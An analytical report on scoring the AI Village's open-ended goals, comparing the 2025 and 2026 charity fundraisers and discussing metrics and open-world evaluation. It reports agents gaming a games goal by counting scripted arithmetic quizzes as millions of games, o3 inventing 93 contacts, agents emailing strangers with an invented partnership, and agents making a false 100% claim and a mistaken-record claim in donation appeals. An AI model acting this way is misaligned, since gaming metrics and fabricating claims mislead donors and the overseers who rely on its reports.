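# Scoring Open-Ended Goals in the AI Village

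## The AI Village and the goals it set

The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents pursue goals on the live internet, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Each agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, connected to software that lets it click, type, run commands and send messages. The non-profit AI Digest started the experiment in April 2025 with four agents and has run it on weekdays since. Anyone can watch the agents live or scroll back through what they did.

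The goals are open-ended, so the agents have to decide how to pursue them and often what counts as success. To raise money, for example, agents first have to pick a charity, set up a donation page and work out who might give. Some goals produce a number that anybody can look up, but others produce many websites and documents, and judging how well the agents did then takes some thought.

### Who runs it

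AI Digest has published interactive explainers and demonstrations of AI since October 2023. According to its 2025 funding appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, AI Digest is a team of three whose parent organisation is Sage, a US charity. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $550,000 to Sage for the explainers and demos. AI Digest's staff, the organisers, set the Village's goals, maintain its software and occasionally step in.

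The idea came largely from Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher. He suggested it to Sage in August 2024 and argued for it in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), where he also promised $100,000. The pitch compares the Village to a well-known kind of chart that shows how successive versions of the image generator Midjourney draw the same prompt. Such a chart conveys progress better than Midjourney's revenue or benchmark scores would, and Kokotajlo wanted a similar "qualitative benchmark" of what agents can do, and tend to do, when left to themselves. One weakness of the comparison is that the Midjourney chart changes only the model, while nearly everything else in the Village has changed too.

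### What each agent has

Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account for email and documents, a GitHub account for hosting code, and access to a group chat with the other agents. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, 2026), the organisers' FAQ, explains how a model operates its computer. The model receives a prompt describing its situation and replies with one action from a menu, such as a click at certain coordinates. The Village's server performs the action, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model in a new prompt. The model then picks its next action, and the cycle repeats until the day's running time is over.

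A model can take in only so much text at once, so the agents also need a memory. Every 40 actions or so, the software prompts the agent to write down whatever it wants to keep. The agent then starts afresh with its notes and the most recent events. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them, and some information gets lost. Binksmith mentions agents that stop recording that they have a Twitter account and never tweet again.

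The notes carry over from one goal to the next, which matters for scoring because an agent that has spent a year in the Village brings a year of habits to a new goal, some of them bad. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (2026), the organisers' review of the first nine months, Tekofsky describes how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote down one interface error after another and came to expect that its next misclick would also be a bug. The Village normally runs only one copy of each model, so it is unknown whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have done the same.

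The scaffolding, meaning the software around the models, is almost the same for all of them. Gemini models get a few extra reminders about clicking, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, uses only typed commands. To check whether the scaffolding was holding the models back, the organisers added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Anthropic's Claude Code. Over four months, they noticed no major difference between the two copies. This informal observation offers some reassurance that poor results in the Village are not simply the fault of its scaffolding.

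### What changed, and when

Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026), who followed the project as an outside observer, describes its growth from four agents running two hours a day to 27 agents running eight. The steps in between matter to anyone who wants to set a result from 2025 beside one from 2026. AI Digest's timeline of the Village logs many of them by date. (The same timeline carries a summary of each goal, but Claude models write these, and each comes with a warning that it might contain inaccuracies.)

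| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Four agents start, at 2 hours each weekday; the audience can write in the chat |
| Late June to mid-July 2025 | The organisers close the chat to the audience, midway through the store contest (Tekofsky) |
| 18 July 2025 | Running time rises to 3 hours (AI Digest) |
| 18 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 join, which makes seven agents (AI Digest) |
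| 22 October 2025 | Running time rises to 4 hours (AI Digest) |
| October to December 2025 | Ten agents (Tekofsky) |
| By spring 2026 | Two chat rooms, one for the strongest models and one for the others |
| April 2026 | Agents must ask the organisers before they contact strangers |
| June 2026 | More than 15 agents (Binksmith) |
| By July 2026 | Running time reaches 8 hours |

Several of these dates are uncertain. The organisers disagree about when the chat closed. Binksmith's FAQ says that viewers could write to the agents from April to August 2025, while Tekofsky puts the change midway through the store contest, which was over by 16 July. Tekofsky's date is probably the better one, since it is tied to a particular goal and Tekofsky's review also describes July to September as a period with no humans in chat. The date matters because, while the chat was open, viewers got the agents unstuck,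 sent them on errands and sometimes trolled them. Binksmith's *Introducing the AI Village* (2025) reports that in the first week the agents made a profile picture with ChatGPT because a viewer suggested it.

The move to four hours a day is doubtful too. Tekofsky gives "4-5 hours a day" for the last quarter of 2025, and the timeline's figures suggest five. It lists 46 hours for the goal that ran from 20 to 31 October, a period with two weekdays before the change and eight after it. Three hours a day before the change and five after it add up to exactly 46, while four after it would give only 38. The Village was running four hours a day by May 2026.

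The change to eight hours has no announced date. Binksmith's FAQ of 16 June 2026 still lists four hours, from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pacific time, while a late July copy on the AI Village newsletter's site lists eight, from 9 to 5. The later copy still says "four hours" in another passage further down, evidently because nobody updated the rest of the text. The machine-written summaries narrow down the date somewhat. AI Digest's *OpenStag Addons*, on the week of 29 June, describes an agent writing essays from 9:01 a.m. until after 4:30 p.m. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), on the week of 8 June, also describes agents working in the late afternoon, but there was a live event that week and the organisers may have made an exception.

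The two rooms are called #best and #rest. The first holds the most capable model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus the best open-source model, and the second holds all the other agents. The organisers wanted to see the newest models work without distraction from weaker ones, and to see how the older ones fare. This split dates back to at least mid-March 2026, because a code repository from the week of Day 349 (16 March) mentions #best in its description. The rooms often have different goals, so a result from 2026 may come from only four or five agents while a dozen others worked on something unrelated.

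The rule about strangers came after the 2025 holidays, when the organisers asked the agents to perform acts of kindness and some sent thank-you emails. The developer Simon Willison described one email, credited to Claude Opus 4.5, that thanked a man for his contributions to computing. The man did not appreciate being thanked by a machine. The organisers first prompted the agents not to send unsolicited messages. Later they added a tool that lets an agent submit a recipient and text for a human to approve or refuse. According to the machine-written account in AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, the tool arrived on Day 378, 14 April 2026, during that year's fundraiser. Agents do not need approval to reply to people who write to them first.

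The eight-hour day is the most recent running time in the organisers' FAQ. AI Digest's home page lists several posts above its Village highlights for July 2026, most of them about the Village, but no new running time or room arrangement appears in their titles. The top post offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who analyse the Village's data.

### The goals

The organisers set a goal by posting a message in the chat, and a reminder of it stays in each agent's prompt. In 2025 a goal lasted from one week to more than a month. By June 2026 they usually set a new one each Monday. Most of the numbers worth comparing come from a handful of these goals.

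The first was the 2025 fundraiser, whose goal was "Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it". It ran from early April to early May, and the agents raised about $2,000, mainly for Helen Keller International. The organisers repeated the idea around the Village's first anniversary, in spring 2026, with Doctors Without Borders as the charity. Only the #best room took part, and its agents, which were newer models than those in the first fundraiser, raised $510. The #rest room spent those weeks on a role-playing game.

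The agents helped choose their second goal. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* (2025) recounts that they wanted to write an interactive story, and that the organisers gently told them this was a little underwhelming for a team of leading language models. The agents then combined the story with a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) records the final wording, which an organiser posted on 15 May 2025 with an offer to edit it if the agents wished. The target of 100, the natural number to score the event against, therefore came from a Twitter user and not from any estimate of what agents could manage. The event took place in a San Francisco park in June 2025.

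The 2026 counterpart began on 8 June with the instruction "Organize an event!" and no target. The agents in #best chose a date that left them five days to prepare. AI Digest had assigned an experienced human event organiser, Larissa Schiavo, to assist them, and she signed the rental agreement for an indoor venue on the first day. In 2025 she had volunteered as facilitator only shortly before the event.

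The store contest ran from 26 June 2025 to the middle of July, and Claude Opus 4 won. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* (2025), quotes the goal as "Create your own merch store. Whichever agent's store makes the most profit wins!" Of all the goals, this one comes closest to specifying how success would be measured. As an outside check, an organiser reviewed the agents' accounts at Printful, the service that prints and ships the goods, according to the organiser's closing message in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025).

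Many other goals have no such number. In October 2025 the organisers asked the agents to "Reduce global poverty as much as you can". The wording suggests a quantity, but nobody could say how to measure it. The agents built a web page that checks whether a person qualifies for benefits and wrote to charities about it. Two weeks earlier, the message in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) had told the agents that they would get no goal that week and should each find their own. The agents have also spent weeks on mutual "therapy", personality tests and building personal websites. An evaluator can still count what the agents made, or read the logs and form a judgement.

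### Terms, and how the numbers differ from benchmark scores

An **outcome metric** is a number that measures what changed in the world by the end of a goal, such as dollars donated or people attending. The **lineup** is the set of models that took part in a goal, including any that the organisers added or removed partway through. The 2025 fundraiser never had more than four agents at a time, but its lineup was seven models because the organisers replaced GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet within the first month. Only Claude 3.7 Sonnet took part from start to finish. A **season** is a period the Village spent on one goal. The organisers numbered the first three (the fundraiser, the event and the store contest).

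The Village's time can be measured in two units. A **runtime hour** is one hour during which the Village is running, however many agents are active, and an **agent-hour** is one agent running for one hour. A week in April 2025, with four agents running two hours a day, had 10 runtime hours and 40 agent-hours. A full week at the size Kozobarich describes, with 27 agents running eight hours a day, has 40 runtime hours and 1,080 agent-hours. The Village's effort therefore grew fourfold in runtime hours but 27-fold in agent-hours, and a figure such as dollars per hour depends on which unit is used.

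AI Digest's pages label their totals "agent hours", but the totals are runtime hours. For example, AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) lists 20 agent hours for a five-day goal at four hours a day, although four agents alone would have made 80. The day numbers count calendar days from 2 April 2025, including weekends, when the agents normally do not run.

These numbers are outcome metrics, not benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that a tester gives to every model under the same conditions and marks by the same rules. Its score is usually a percentage, and someone else can rerun the test to check it. An outcome metric has no fixed tasks and usually no maximum. A donation total depends on the agents, but also on how many people were watching, whether those people could talk to the agents, and how many hours the agents had. Tekofsky's review therefore calls the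 Village's events "existence proofs", which show that agents can do something but not how often they would. The organisers cannot find out simply by repeating a goal, because the conditions change. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) points out that the first fundraiser run by AI agents has already happened, and that by the second, agents were no longer a novelty to the public.

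Kokotajlo saw the lack of fixed tasks as an advantage and called the Village "kinda an anti-benchmark", since it shows what agents do when no one has divided the problem into pieces for them. Kokotajlo thought most of the agents' plans at the time failed because the agents did not know the limits of their own abilities, which a test made of tasks already divided up would tend to hide. In the discussion below the pitch, one reader worried that a scaled-up Village might become a test that AI companies could easily repeat and so optimise against. Kokotajlo agreed that helping the companies go faster was the main concern. So far the Village has avoided this problem because it is hard to repeat, which also makes its scores hard to compare.

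## Choosing what to measure for each goal

A goal in the Village is usually one sentence long, and a scorer has to turn it into a number. This was easy for the store contest, whose wording specified what to look up and how to rank the agents, but harder for the global poverty goal, which specified neither.

### Four kinds of goal

Most of the Village's goals are one of four kinds. The agents may have to maximise a quantity (raise as much money as possible), reach a target (get 100 people to an event) or win a contest (make the most profit). Goals of the fourth kind, such as the one about global poverty, do not specify a quantity.

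A small change of wording can turn the same activity into a different kind of goal. For the 2026 event, the organisers left out the earlier target of 100 people. According to AI Digest's machine-written summary, 15 people came, which would clearly have missed the old target but is hard to score under the new wording.

For every kind of goal, the scorer needs a primary metric to judge how well the agents did and a secondary metric to help interpret the first. The scorer also has to decide when to count and work out what a zero would mean. The table shows a reasonable choice for one goal of each kind, though others are possible, especially in the last row.

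| Kind of goal | Primary metric | Secondary metric | When to count | What a zero would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise a quantity ("raise as much money as you can") | Dollars recorded on the donation pages | Number of donors | At a closing time announced at the start | The appeal failed, or nobody saw it |
| Reach a target ("100 people in person") | People present | People who had said they would come | At a set point during the event | There was no event, or nobody turned up |
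| Win a contest ("most profit wins") | Profit in each store's Printful account | Number of orders | At the same moment for every store | No sales, or sales at cost price |
| No stated quantity ("reduce global poverty") | People who found a benefit they could claim through the agents' website | Charities that started using the website | On the last day, and again some weeks later | Nobody benefited, nobody has benefited yet, or nobody kept count |

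The secondary metric is meant to show when the primary one is misleading. According to AI Digest's machine-written account of the 2026 fundraiser, the $510 came from 17 donors, an average of $30. If one rich viewer had given $500, the total would be the same but would be much weaker evidence of the agents' ability to persuade people.

Results keep changing after a goal ends, so it matters when they are counted. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers during the week when the agents wrote Substack newsletters, and it had 106 by the time Tekofsky wrote the review of 2025. Either figure is fine to report as long as every agent's subscribers are counted at the same time.

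Scores of zero need the most care. At the end of the store contest, o3 believed it had no orders, but the organiser checked its Printful account and found eight, according to the closing message on AI Digest's page. Gemini 2.5 Pro has another false zero: the machine-written summary in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* says that technical trouble kept it from ever listing a product, but the organiser's message reports that it had four orders and $22 of profit.

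The zero for global poverty may be real, but it is hard to interpret. According to a machine-written account in AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the agents began emailing charities on 28 October, three days before the goal ended. They wrote to more than 50 organisations and received only one polite refusal and a few automatic replies. By that account, the agents had no real-world impact. But three days is very little time for a charity to look at an unknown tool, let alone adopt it, and the working version of the website was password-protected. The zero therefore mostly reflects how late the agents started their outreach, and it is still unclear whether anyone would have wanted the tool.

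### How agents read the wording

A goal of "as much as you can" has no end point, and agents tend to set one themselves. During the 2026 fundraiser, according to the same machine-written account, the agents spent weeks celebrating that they had beaten the previous year's total, which they took to be $232 from a page belonging to one of the Claude Sonnet agents. On Day 378, an organiser told them that the real total was $1,984. Until then, they had been working towards a mistaken target that they had already reached, and nobody can tell how much more they would have raised if they had known the right figure.

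Some goals come with two metrics that can produce different winners. The goal in AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025) suggests counting completed games, but the organisers' announcement in August 2025 also said that the agent with "the most impressive game-playing skills" would win. The machine-written summary uses the count and names Claude Opus 4.1 as the likely winner with two games. One of these was 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges numbered tiles to reach 2048, and Opus 4.1 got to 256. Tekofsky judges by skill and gives the win to Claude Opus 4.

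The organisers tried the idea again in June 2026, when the #rest room's goal was to beat as many games as possible. According to the machine-written part of AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), the agents found they could write programs to answer arithmetic quizzes and count each answer as a game. Claude Sonnet 4.6's count passed two million games on the third day. On the fourth day, an organiser objected that arithmetic had "basically zero impressiveness" and wasn't a video game.

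AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) records that the organisers changed the wording a week later, telling the agents to play through the screen as a human would, without code or solvers. This closed the loophole but left the scorer with no way to put a number on difficulty, since there is no common scale for chess and 1980s text adventures. The machine-written summary counts wins instead. It praises Claude Opus 4.6 for winning twelve different games and credits Claude Haiku 4.5 with more than 13 victories in Hangman and arithmetic.

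Agents can treat a number as the goal even when the organisers meant it as a limit. In May 2026 the organisers asked the agents to run YouTube channels, favour quality over quantity, and release between one and ten videos each. Several agents released ten on the first day. AI Digest's summary quotes the organiser calling this "the opposite of what this week's goal was about".

Contest results can also depend on more than skill. Tekofsky reports that in the Village's chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. A table of wins would therefore have ranked the agents partly by their willingness to use it. In AI Digest's *Challenge each other*, the agents had to pick challenges they thought they would win. An agent's score there depends on its skill, how well it judges its own strengths, and whose challenges get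 played.

In most of these cases, the scorer can fix the problem by writing down what counts as one unit before the goal starts. For example, a game might count once, and only if the agent chose its own moves. The scorer should also tell the agents this rule, because otherwise a low score may only mean that they guessed it wrong.

### What the number is supposed to reflect

A metric can be clear and still measure the wrong thing. Test designers use the term "construct" for the ability a score is supposed to reflect. An IQ test yields a count of correct answers, and the construct is intelligence. That count can be accurate and still be a poor measure of intelligence.

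The fundraiser is measured in dollars raised, which might reflect how well the agents persuade people to give, how many people were watching, or how much the public enjoyed the novelty of a charity drive run by AI. Tekofsky attributes the lower total in 2026 mainly to a smaller audience and faded novelty, and thinks the 2025 agents were obviously not better fundraisers.

This is probably right, but some of the shortfall does reflect the newer agents' ability, because choosing whom to ask is a large part of fundraising. Tekofsky also mentions that they aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, on websites built for AI agents, and most of that audience has no money.

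What the organisers ended up measuring was also partly luck. In the discussion below *My pitch for the AI Village*, one of them wrote that "make as much money as possible" had been a leading candidate for the first goal. They chose charity because the agents had no bank accounts. A business's revenue depends on whether people want what it sells, while donations also depend on generosity, so the switch changed what could be measured in dollars.

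Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whose money and attendance should count. A commenter from Lighthaven, a venue the agents had approached about hosting the 2025 event, said it had declined largely because an event there "felt more fake" than one at a mainstream venue. The commenter wanted to see whether the agents could win over people who weren't already interested in AI. An organiser mostly agreed, but pointed out that asking sympathetic people for help is a good strategy, and that it would be informative to see when agents work this out for themselves.

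Both have a point, because they have different constructs in mind. Donations and visits from the Village's regular followers shouldn't count towards a claim that agents can persuade strangers, but they should count towards a claim that agents can get something done by any honest means. The scorer has to say which claim the number is for, preferably before knowing the number.

In September 2025, the agents ran an experiment on human subjects and recruited 39 participants. This is decent evidence that they could recruit people but no evidence that they could do research, because, as Tekofsky notes, the experiment had no control condition to compare its results with.

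### Six recommendations for open-world evaluations

The Village is one of a growing number of projects that give AI agents long real-world tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) surveys these projects and calls them open-world evaluations. An open-world evaluation is a long, messy, real-world task that evaluators give to an agent once or a few times and judge mainly by reading its logs closely.

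Five features help identify this kind of evaluation: the agent works with live services and real people, the task would take a person days or weeks, there are only a few tasks, humans may help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and the evaluators rely on the logs more than on a single score. No feature is decisive alone. The paper includes the Village in its survey, and Tekofsky is one of its co-authors, so its view of the project is not fully independent.

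Kapoor and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate an agent's ability, because developers can train for any task precise enough to be a benchmark. Benchmarks can also understate it, because an agent may fail on something incidental, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots). Open-world evaluations avoid some of these problems but are hard to standardise. Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for running them, all of which apply to the Village's goals.

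1. State the construct, and what would follow from a success. For the fundraiser, the organisers could have announced that they wanted to know whether agents can get donations from people who had never heard of the Village.
2. Let humans help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did. For the 2025 event, this would include the organiser's instruction to give up on venues and use a public park, which only a machine-written summary describes. The paper itself lists the human role in the Village as "setup-only", which doesn't fit the months when viewers were advising the agents in the chat.
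3. Analyse the logs and publish them. The organisers now give researchers more than a year of transcripts, as Binksmith explains, so somebody could check how many charities really replied during the poverty goal.
4. Watch the agents in real time, for example with a second AI that flags anything odd. The paper's own example is the Village, where agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Many of these went out during the poverty goal, and a monitor might have caught the first one that contained an invented partnership.
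5. Do a dry run. A one-day trial of the June 2026 games goal would probably have exposed the arithmetic trick. A fundraiser is harder to rehearse, since a public trial uses up some of the novelty, but the agents could practise everything up to publishing the donation page. Kapoor and colleagues did something similar with an agent that published an iPhone app, ending their rehearsals before it submitted anything to Apple.
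6. Report the cost. Binksmith puts the whole Village at around $10,000 a month in June 2026. To say what it cost to raise $510, a scorer would need the #best room's share of the bill during the fundraiser.

The construct comes first in the paper's list and is the easiest for the Village to fix. The organisers would need to add one sentence to the message that sets the goal, or write a private note if they would rather not influence the agents.

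### Whether to score the Village at all

The organisers wanted to show the public what current agents can do, not to produce scores, so they keep to one canonical Village instead of running each goal many times. If the results are existence proofs, as Tekofsky calls them, the exact numbers hardly matter. The event in the park proved that agents can bring people together in person, and it would have proved this with either 15 guests or 40.

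Kokotajlo goes further and argues for a "qualitative benchmark", because he thinks the numbers leave out the most informative part. The 2025 event supports his view. While the agents were planning it, o3 made up a list of 93 contacts. The other agents believed it was real, and Tekofsky estimates that the team lost more than eight hours to it. Nobody could guess this from the attendance figure. Kokotajlo also said in the discussion that he would like to see the agents do philosophy, make difficult ethical and political decisions, and examine their own values. An organiser who wanted good scores would avoid such goals, because progress on them is hard to count.

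The organisers also use numbers to compare agents, not only as existence proofs. Tekofsky's review says that agents from late 2025 "substantially outperformed" earlier ones, and supports this partly with counts, such as Claude Opus 4.5's 15 chess matches against Claude 3.7 Sonnet's eight. Such comparisons need a metric. The podcaster Wiblin (2026) also includes the Village among the best attempts so far to measure how AI copes with messy, real-world work. If people are going to draw such conclusions, it is better to choose the metric in advance than to pick whichever number looks striking afterwards.

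Another objection is that good scores could do harm. One commenter on *My pitch for the AI Village* thought that tests of AI capabilities are probably bad on balance unless their makers stop AI companies from using them to improve their models. The commenter feared that the Village was building tools to run open-world evaluations at scale, and that less careful people would copy it. Another commenter brought up ImageNet, an image-recognition test. A neural network's success on it in 2012 helped set off the modern AI boom.

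Kokotajlo shared the worry but had already answered it in the pitch. He wrote that the same argument would count against METR and Apollo, which test AI models for dangerous abilities, and that he thinks their work is probably good.

In the discussion he called his position a "leap of faith in humanity". He mainly hoped that people outside the companies would realise in time how little anyone understands these systems, which they can't do without knowing what AI can do. He then asked in return whether he should be asking AI companies to keep quiet about their models' abilities.

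The commenter replied that this wasn't a fair reversal, because sharing what is already known about AI is different from building a test that companies can use to make progress. The commenter was worried by how easily companies could repeat the test. The commenter seems right on this narrow point. Kokotajlo's reply is a good defence of telling the public about AI, but the public can learn a lot from a single fundraiser even if nobody repeats it.

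A fundraiser would make a poor training exercise, since a company would need new interested donors for every attempt. Games goals are easier to train on, because a company can run a text adventure thousands of times at almost no cost. The commenter's minimum condition was that AI companies should never have direct access to the test. For a games goal, the organisers could partly meet this condition by announcing the scoring rule in advance and keeping the list of games private until the week begins.

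## Money raised for charity in 2025 and 2026

The agents raised $1,984 for charity in spring 2025, and newer agents raised $510, about a quarter as much, in spring 2026. The goal was nearly the same both times, and outside services recorded the gifts, which should make the totals easier to compare than most results in the Village. However, the two campaigns ran under different rules, and each total depends on decisions about which gifts to count.

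### The two campaigns

The first campaign ran from 2 April to 9 May 2025. AI Digest's timeline lists 66 hours, while Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes 30 days at about two hours a day, or about 60 hours. There were always four agents, but not all of them were useful throughout. GPT-4o kept pausing itself until GPT-4.1 replaced it, and GPT-4.1 got in the others' way so much that the organisers asked it to go to sleep.

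Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the public work. It set up a page on the fundraising site JustGiving, ran a Twitter account that gained hundreds of followers, held a question-and-answer session and sent out a press release. It also posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism. o1 worked on Reddit, where it wrote comments to build a good standing before posting any appeals, but Reddit suspended it for being a bot. The agents didn't need permission to contact people, and viewers could talk to them in the chat throughout.

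Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with most of the money. This is probably fair, given how little the other agents got done, but it is a judgement, because the donation pages were all in Claude's name and don't show which agent persuaded a donor.

The second campaign began around 2 April 2026, the Village's first anniversary, and raised money for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many of the appeals and published them on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers, under the name gemini-3-1-pro. In *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, Gemini wrote that 12 agents were running the campaign. In *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (2026), posted on 10 April, it listed only four: itself, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Four is the better figure, since the agents in the #rest room were busy with their role-playing game. Claude Opus 4.7 and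 Kimi K2.6, an open-source model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, joined for the last few days.

According to Tekofsky, the organisers wanted to give the 2026 agents about as many hours as their predecessors, and they seem to have done so. The last dated events in AI Digest's machine-written account of the period are from 24 April, and four hours every weekday from 2 to 24 April would make 68 runtime hours. There were four agents for most of that time, so the agent-hours were similar too, and a lack of working time can't explain the lower total.

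Most of the promotion in 2026 was on ClawPrint, The Colony and 4claw, which are websites for AI agents. The agents also used DEV Community and X (formerly Twitter), and made a promotional video and a quiz about the Village. They had to wait for the organisers' approval to post on sites such as Reddit, GitHub and the EA Forum, and in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026), Gemini reported that several requests were still unanswered. According to the machine-written account, a bug lost all the requests from the approval tool's first day.

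| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 April to 9 May | About 2 to 24 April |
| Runtime hours | 60 to 66 | About 68 |
| Agents at any one time | 4 | 4, with 2 more near the end |
| Charities | Helen Keller International, Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Unsolicited appeals to people | Allowed | Only with the organisers' approval |
| Total raised | $1,984 | $510 |
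| Donors | 26 | 17 |
| Average gift | $76 | $30 |

### Deciding which dollars count

The scorer needs a list of every page that took donations. In 2025 there were two. JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* shows $1,481.00, and JustGiving's *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium* shows $502.26, which the agents and organisers reported as $503. The exact total is $1,983.26, about a quarter of it from the Malaria Consortium page. The agents opened that page for supporters in the EU, who couldn't give to Helen Keller International because of restrictions on cross-border donations.

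Some donors may also have given outside JustGiving. In their last-day appeal on the EA Forum, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, the agents told donors they could give cryptocurrency through a service called The Giving Block. On the same day, Claude 3.7 Sonnet emailed someone who had offered one SOL, a unit of the cryptocurrency Solana, according to the machine-written account in AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*. If that person gave it through The Giving Block, the JustGiving pages might not include it.

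The 2026 campaign also took donations through two systems, the donation platform Every.org and MSF's own DonorDrive. The Every.org page, *AI Village Turns 1* (2026), shows $505, and Every.org's profile of *Doctors Without Borders/Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF)* lists 16 supporters for the campaign. The published total is $510 from 17 donors, so one more person presumably gave $5 through DonorDrive.

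Fees make less difference. JustGiving says on both pages that charities pay a small fee, so the 2025 figures are gross totals that include money the charities didn't keep. Every.org advertises a platform fee of zero, although a card company might still charge a fee. Even if JustGiving had taken a tenth of the 2025 donations, the charities would have received almost $1,800, and the gap between the years would hardly have changed. Gross totals are the simplest to report because both platforms show them. On the Malaria Consortium page, Claude wrongly promised donors that 100% of their money would go to the charity's work, although the notice about the fee appears further down the same page.

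The 2026 result depends heavily on the cut-off date. The agents had announced that the campaign would end at 2 p.m. Pacific time on 10 April, and an hour and a half before then they had raised $235. They continued the campaign for two more weeks, and the total more than doubled. In 2025, the exact cut-off date made no difference. The last-day appeal gave the total as $1,984, which was also the final figure, and the Helen Keller page still shows the same $1,481.

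Some of the later donations in 2026 may have been payments for work. In *New YouTube Video* (2026), Gemini offered code reviews and custom scripts in exchange for donations to MSF. If somebody gave $20 for a script, MSF still received $20, and the donation should count toward a goal of raising as much money as possible. But it would be weaker evidence that agents can persuade people to be generous, so a scorer interested in that should list such payments separately.

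The same goes for gifts from the organisers and from regular viewers. Staff gifts are the more serious problem, because staff who donate change the number they want to measure. The organisers could rule out these gifts in advance or report them on a separate line. Leaving out gifts from regular viewers would be too strict, because there would be little left to score. Tekofsky writes that people who followed the agents' progress were the main source of donations in 2025.

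The totals may also include gifts that people would have made anyway. Someone who gives to Helen Keller International every year might have done so through Claude's page in 2025, and the charity would have gained nothing from the agents' work. The organisers did not ask the 2025 donors why they gave. For 2026, the Every.org page displays messages from five donors, which offer some evidence of their motives. All five thank or congratulate the agents, and only two also praise the charity or the cause. These five probably wouldn't have given to MSF that month without the Village, though some might have given the money to another charity.

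Scoring the campaigns by the percentage of their target raised doesn't avoid these problems, because the agents chose the targets themselves and a lower one would have made either campaign look better. In 2025 they asked for $3,500 for each of two charities, a sum they believed could save a child's life, and raised 28% of the combined $7,000. In 2026 they asked for $5,000 and raised 10% of it.

### Donors and the size of their gifts

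A scorer would want to know the median gift as well as the number of donors, because one very large gift can raise the average but hardly affects the median. The share of money from strangers would show how far the appeal reached beyond people who were already watching.

Of these three figures, only the number of donors is public for both years. The agents' last-day appeal in 2025 lists 17 supporters for Helen Keller International and nine for Malaria Consortium, so there were 26 donors, or slightly fewer if anyone gave to both. The average gift was about $76 in 2025, compared with $30 in 2026.

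More is known about 2026 because the agents posted regular updates. The first two totals in the table below come from Gemini 3.1 Pro's account on the EA Forum (Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot), 2026), and the third comes from *We hit $205 raised!*, a post on DEV Community. Most of the later figures come from the deadline-day post and two others by Gemini, *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!* (2026) and *Sprint to $500* (2026). The agents reported these totals themselves, but they took them from the donation platforms' live data, and the final figure is within $5 of Every.org's.

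| Date in 2026 | Total | Donors | New since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | $65 | 2 | |
| 7 April | $115 | 3 | $50 from 1 donor |
| 9 April | $205 | 5 | $90 from 2 donors |
| 10 April | $235 | 6 | $30 from 1 donor |
| About 14 April | $320 | 12 | $85 from 6 donors |
| Later in April | $330 | 13 | $10 from 1 donor |
| Later in April | $350 | 14 | $20 from 1 donor |
| End of campaign | $510 | 17 | $160 from 3 donors |

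The total never rose by more than $160 between two updates, so no single gift can have been larger than that, and one rich viewer cannot have given most of the money raised in 2026. The median gift was probably below the average of $30, since the six people who gave between 10 and 14 April averaged $14.

A single large gift from a rich viewer could explain why the average donation was higher in 2025 than in 2026. If one donor gave about $1,230, the other 25 gave an average of $30 each, the same as in 2026. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out. A list of the 26 amounts, without names, would show whether it did.

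The share from strangers is harder to work out. At least two of the 17 donors in 2026 already knew the agents. One had helped Gemini verify its account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Another gift came jointly from a person and their Claude Opus 4.6 agent, who mentioned earlier conversations with the Village in their message. The other donors may be strangers or may have watched the Village for a year.

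### The $232 mistake

The agents were careful about their own total, inviting readers in several posts to check it against the platforms' data, but much less careful about the $232 they were trying to beat. They took that figure from another agent's page and evidently didn't look at the 2025 donation pages. It may have been an early running total, since Binksmith reported $300 one week into the 2025 campaign.

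The agents soon used the false record to ask for donations. When they had raised $205 from five donors, Gemini asked on DEV Community for a sixth to help them beat the previous year's $232. The sixth donor gave $30, bringing the total to $235. Gemini announced this in *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!*, and the agents set a new target of $250. The donor may well have given the $30 to help break the record, which was actually $1,984.

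The agents probably believed in the false record for less than two weeks, although it was "weeks" according to AI Digest's machine-written account. The campaign began around 2 April, and an organiser corrected them on 14 April, four days after they announced that they had passed $232. Gemini then rewrote one of its posts to explain the misconception and ask for $2,000 instead.

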